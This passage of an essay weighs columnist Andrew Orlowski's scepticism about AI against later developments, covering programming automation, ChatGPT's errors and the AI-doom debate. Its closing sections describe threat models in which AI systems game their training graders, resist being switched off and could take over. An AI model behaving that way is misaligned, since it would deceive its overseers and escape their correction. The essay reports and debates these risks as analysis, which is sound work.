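Orlowski recalls on his website that he was the only sceptical voice at the Lords inquiry. That overstates it, since Cellan-Jones told the same session that AI was possibly at "peak hype" and that people had been far too optimistic about driverless cars. But Orlowski was more sceptical than Cellan-Jones, and he gave the peers a forecast, which his 2016 column had not contained. He said expectations of AI far exceeded what people could be seeing in "five or 10 years, at the very least".

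He based his doubt on a paradox that the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out about thirty years earlier. It is relatively easy to make computers play games at an adult level, but extremely difficult to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. Orlowski added that machine learning research had drifted apart from robotics. Machine learning researchers wanted clean data, while roboticists complained that the algorithms were too slow to stop a robot hitting an old lady crossing the road. Large productivity gains from AI would need a leap in automation, but he saw only small yearly advances and knew of no self-driving truck that could park.

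The forecast looked sound for its first five years, to October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and he was wrong about desk work well before the ten years were up. He is still largely right about physical work, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

Moravec's paradox should have made him more worried about desk work. If reasoning is easier for a machine than walking across a cluttered room, then accountants and programmers have more to fear than plumbers. That is roughly the middle-class nightmare he had dismissed at the Barbican. He seems to have assumed that AI couldn't change the economy much without robots, but software can do desk work without them.

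### Programmers and the hollow professions

The clearest test of Orlowski's doubts comes from programming, his former trade. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and from July to September the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

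These figures measure tasks, not jobs. Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes, and 45 times as much code isn't necessarily 45 times as useful. Anthropic still employs engineers, who increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work. If each programmer can do more, whether a company needs fewer of them depends on how much extra software it wants. An AI company competing with rivals wants a great deal, but other employers may not.

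The figures don't weaken Orlowski's claim about 2016, and they don't show that programmers are losing their jobs now, but they count heavily against what he said in 2015. Writing software takes judgement and some creativity, and he had called it a fantasy that machines would take such work by being good at it. These engineers hadn't made it easier by first making their work mechanical, since programming at a leading AI company was among the office jobs least like reading a script off a screen.

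Capable machines also weaken the argument in his 2006 column that an intelligent computer would help people less than they imagined, because the world has plenty of intelligence and rarely applies it to pressing problems. His hurried GP suggests otherwise. A patient gets ten minutes because trained attention is scarce and expensive, and a machine that could supply more of it would be useful even if people became no wiser about which problems to tackle.

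His complaint about the professions still holds, because it never depended on the machines being stupid. A doctor who doesn't look up from the screen is giving poor care whether the advice on it comes from a committee or from an excellent AI. But he was wrong to use the complaint as a reason to think the fear of automation was misplaced, since professionals can have bad habits and still face competition from capable machines.

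The habit may even get worse as the machine improves, because people have more reason to defer to one that is usually right. At 45 times the volume, an engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500. Most people can't read nearly that much code carefully in a day, so some of the reviewing has to rest on trust or on other software. Lanier remarked in the 1990s that users with an antagonistic attitude towards computers seem to get the best results from them, but that attitude is hard to keep up when reviewing 4,500 lines a day.

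## How much of this returned in his columns on ChatGPT and AI doom?

Much of what Orlowski had written at The Register returned in *We need to calm down about artificial intelligence*, his Spiked column of 9 December 2022. He later used the same ideas to argue against AI doom, the view that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Within days of ChatGPT's release, people had pasted so many of its answers into Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that the site temporarily banned them. The answers took almost no effort to produce, and programmers had trouble checking them because they were often wrong but looked right. In the column, Orlowski cited the ban as evidence that ChatGPT was overrated.

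### "Dumber than a rock"

Orlowski opened with some "facts" from ChatGPT: Chad is the only country whose name begins and ends with the same letter; sharks and dolphins can fly, but not as fast as a falcon, the fastest marine mammal; and Nixon and Ford never had anything to do with each other, although Gerald Ford was Richard Nixon's vice-president. He then quoted Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who had wondered whether ChatGPT might be the beginning of the end for white-collar work. Orlowski asked how the program could be "risibly stupid" and also good enough to make people redundant, and answered that reporters had decided to believe in it.

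It's a good question, but another answer is that the program was bad at some things and good at others. A chatbot that mistakes a falcon for a marine mammal may still write a passable business letter, so people paid to write them have reason to worry.

Orlowski said ChatGPT had taken in almost everything people had written and was producing a pastiche of it. He said it couldn't understand anything and was "dumber than a rock". He added that facsimiles don't usually fool people, or they would be taking stuffed dogs for walks. The comparison doesn't work for everything ChatGPT produced, because a stuffed dog can't do anything a dog does, but a close enough imitation of a working computer program will also work.

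Orlowski relied for technical criticism on Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI, who had listed maths, logic, reliability, and physical and psychological reasoning as things ChatGPT struggled with. He also quoted another critic, Filip Piekniewski, who mocked people for having expected AI to replace radiologists and truck drivers by 2020 and now expecting it to replace writers. Orlowski made a similar point about cars in a Telegraph column, *Self-driving cars are going nowhere*. Marcus's list is more useful than Piekniewski's remark because later models can be tested against it. Piekniewski gave a reason to distrust certain forecasters, but little evidence about ChatGPT itself.

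Orlowski accepted that machine learning had uses. His example was old film footage, which the software can sharpen to modern resolution by guessing the missing detail, though he warned that this was expensive and might be no more efficient than older techniques. The example fits his theory well because restored footage only has to look right, unlike an answer about Nixon, which has to be true.

### The 2022 claims in late 2026

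The claim about maths and logic is now badly out of date. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major mathematical problems, even while criticising AI companies for harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They said solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

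This also counts against "pastiche", at least as a limit on what the programs can do. An imitation proof may have the right vocabulary and layout, but one false step makes it invalid. Developers have also changed the training since 2022. Once a model has learned to continue text, they train it on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026), Orlowski still called Claude a "next-word completion engine", which is a fair description of how it produces text but implies no limit on how good the text can be.

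His claim that the machine understands nothing is harder to test because, like Searle's Chinese room argument, it concerns what goes on inside the machine, and no exam result could settle it. The medallists were worried about what mathematicians understand, so their worry doesn't support his claim.

Marcus's point about reliability has lasted better. In *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*, a column of 2 January 2026, Orlowski collected a year's worth of failures. West Midlands Police had banned Israeli football supporters from a match and justified the ban with a report, partly written with AI, that cited violence at games that never took place. The consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report full of AI errors. Police officers have no equivalent of the programs mathematicians use to check proofs. Whether AI can be trusted with a job therefore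 depends partly on how easily someone can check the result, and the difficulty of checking was also the problem at Stack Overflow.

In the same column he wrote that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still couldn't do basic arithmetic. The medallists published their statement eight months later. He also predicted that the AI bubble would "almost certainly burst" in 2026, but by early December it had not. In *the ai bubble is all over now baby*, Marcus also thought 2026 was the likely year. He argued that language models can't be reliable because they have no world model (an internal picture of how things are and how they behave), and that unreliable products make limited profits. But he added that the models would continue to exist. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, as the dot-com crash did, and the internet survived that crash.

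### Cows, QAnon and the prime minister

AI became one of his regular subjects. On Spiked's *Andrew Orlowski* page, six of the 15 columns from May 2024 to June 2026 have titles about AI, and several of those are about its stupidity. He wrote most fully about the fear of AI in columns from 2023 and 2026.

In *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, from March 2023, Orlowski made fun of Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who had asked witnesses from Google, Microsoft and BT how anyone could stop a "long-term planning algorithm" that decided to remove all cows from the planet, or all humans. He argued that no AI in use did long-term planning or was remotely capable of it, that the machine follows people's instructions, and that nobody has to act on its answers. He added that a computer virus can spread because it is tiny, but an AI model is so large that anyone running a server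 would notice one arriving and could turn it off.

These are his most useful arguments about doom because they can be proved wrong, and the one about planning has been. Claude Fable 5.2 worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 hours, which is far beyond the summarising and translating he thought ChatGPT could just about manage, though it wasn't a plan for the future of humanity. The argument about size is still partly right, but it assumes that the operator is paying attention and wants to switch the model off. A company that makes its money from a model may be slow to do that.

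By the end of the year he was writing more about the people who feared AI than about the technology. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published after Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit, he called speculation about killer AI "QAnon for posh people". QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that its followers invent together as they go along. Orlowski thought politicians and advisers were doing the same with AI, except that their story had high status. A Whitehall insider told him that questioning it would end a career. He considered it sensible that the government's 2021 AI strategy had given existential risk three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages.

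He blamed the change on what he said was about $500 million from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to treat AI as a leading danger. He also borrowed the term "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru coined for a family of techno-utopian beliefs. These include singularitarianism, so the people he had mocked in 2010 were now among those he blamed for the panic.

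His column of 3 December 2026, *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI*, criticised the prime minister, Andy Burnham. (An NPC is a video-game character that the computer controls.) Burnham had warned of a "tipping point" at which AI would accelerate beyond human control, and wanted a conversation about "global guardrails". Orlowski replied that climate campaigners had used the same metaphor to push through emergency measures without proper scrutiny, and that international talks appeal to politicians' vanity.

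He has a point about scrutiny, since a panicked government can pass a bad law even when the danger is real. But that doesn't show whether the danger is real. Nor does his other standing objection, that god-like AI doesn't exist and may never exist. Burnham was warning about a machine that companies are trying to build, and precautions should be in place before they succeed.

### What he kept from The Register

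His complaint about credulous reporters came back almost unchanged. In 2006 he attributed the excitement about talking computers to "our own anthropomorphic tendencies", and in January 2026 he wrote that humans are "prone to anthropomorphism". He also reused Hans Christian Andersen's emperor. He called the 2006 column *The Emperor's New AI*, and he ended the one on ChatGPT by casting journalists as the emperor's courtiers.

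Orlowski's comparison with religion became more direct in these columns. At The Register he had used it mostly against Wikipedia and the web. In 2022 he saw "religious undertones" in Roose's warning that "We are not ready" for the forthcoming GPT-4. Three months later he quoted his own earlier column, which called AI and environmentalism two "modern religions", and by the end of 2023 he was writing of a "strange elite cult". The comparison is no better a reason to reject a forecast about AI than it was to reject the Singularity.

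He also kept the idea behind "displacement anxiety", though these columns don't use the phrase. In March 2023 he wrote that politicians who couldn't control the borders or build anything were escaping from reality into speculation about AI. In December he wrote that they were neglecting potholes and hospital waiting lists. In 2026 he contrasted cancer, which is real, with superintelligence, which is hypothetical. He cited an estimate that effective altruists had spent $1.5 billion on the supposed threat, against $25 billion a year spent on cancer research worldwide. On those figures, the altruists' total spending would fund about three weeks of cancer research, which is too little to be much of a distraction.

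The argument also assumes its conclusion. If there were even a 1 percent chance of extinction, a government that worried about it wouldn't be avoiding its real problems. Orlowski first has to show that the danger is imaginary, and to do that he has to rely on his doubts about what the machines can do.

The early and late arguments differ most on self-interest, and any link with the 2010 remark is the reader's inference. In 2010 Orlowski accused rich people of planning their escape, whereas in the later columns officials protect their careers and wealthy donors buy influence. When Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, a document setting out the behaviour and values it wants the model to have, he quoted Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI governance. She argued that the company was promoting theories of AI personality to get a weaker system of accountability for itself. This argument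 is closer to the example of William Playfair, the guru who did well out of confusing times, than to the lifeboat remark.

### Why the lifeboat doesn't carry over

The lifeboat metaphor makes sense as a criticism of people who hope to benefit from the Singularity, but much less sense as a criticism of people who expect AI to kill everybody, including themselves and their donors.

Some of them plainly don't profit from the fear in the meantime, though a critic can still argue that others do. In *Will AI kill us all?*, Doyle (2026) describes the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon may be mistaken, but giving up a job at Anthropic is an unlikely way to profit from that fear. A reader could also accept much of what Orlowski says about the money and be more alarmed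 as a result. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accuses the movement of being too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

Orlowski's doubts about AI's capability apply to predictions of doom as well as to the Singularity because, as he observed in 2023, AI's enthusiasts and doomsayers both expect a god-like machine and disagree only about whether it will malfunction. If progress had stopped at the ChatGPT of 2022, Kurzweil's abundance and human extinction by AI would both have been fantasies. By the same logic, every advance that weakens Orlowski's doubts makes both more plausible.

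He was wrong to call this shared expectation a certainty, though. In *The Problem*, a case for doom from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote only that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

### The case for taking doom seriously

They argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent AI will very probably behave as if it has goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, so building one would be lethally dangerous. They conclude that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they also think governments can prevent it.

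For the first step they point to Go, where in about a year programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. The last step usually rests on the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. This is close to Fletcher's worry about an algorithm with an interest in surviving, but it doesn't require the algorithm to be alive or to have a sense of self. Orlowski wrote that Claude could no more develop a sense of self than a radiator could. He may be right, but a chess program defends its king without one.

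Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, addressed the third step, about wrong goals, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, Orlowski's assurance that the machine follows instructions is too simple, because the machine does whatever its training rewarded, which may only look like following instructions while someone is grading its work.

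The results in mathematics support the claim that AI won't stop at the human level, and they make it hard to argue that the machines are too stupid to be dangerous. But they aren't evidence that a machine's goals will be wrong. A program that nobody can beat at Go threatens no one, and a model could prove theorems and still do exactly as it's told. Evidence about goals would come from how trained models behave when they can get a high score without doing what people wanted.

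Nobody can measure the probability of a takeover either. Bensinger and colleagues quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential risk was above 50 percent. Numbers that far apart are rough personal judgements, but even the lower one would justify much more than three paragraphs on the last page of a government strategy.

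AI can also do serious harm without wiping anyone out. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom, but Orlowski's columns tend to conflate them. His own example of the police report is a safety problem. A program invented football matches and officers believed it, which didn't require superintelligence. Officers may be more likely to believe more capable programs.
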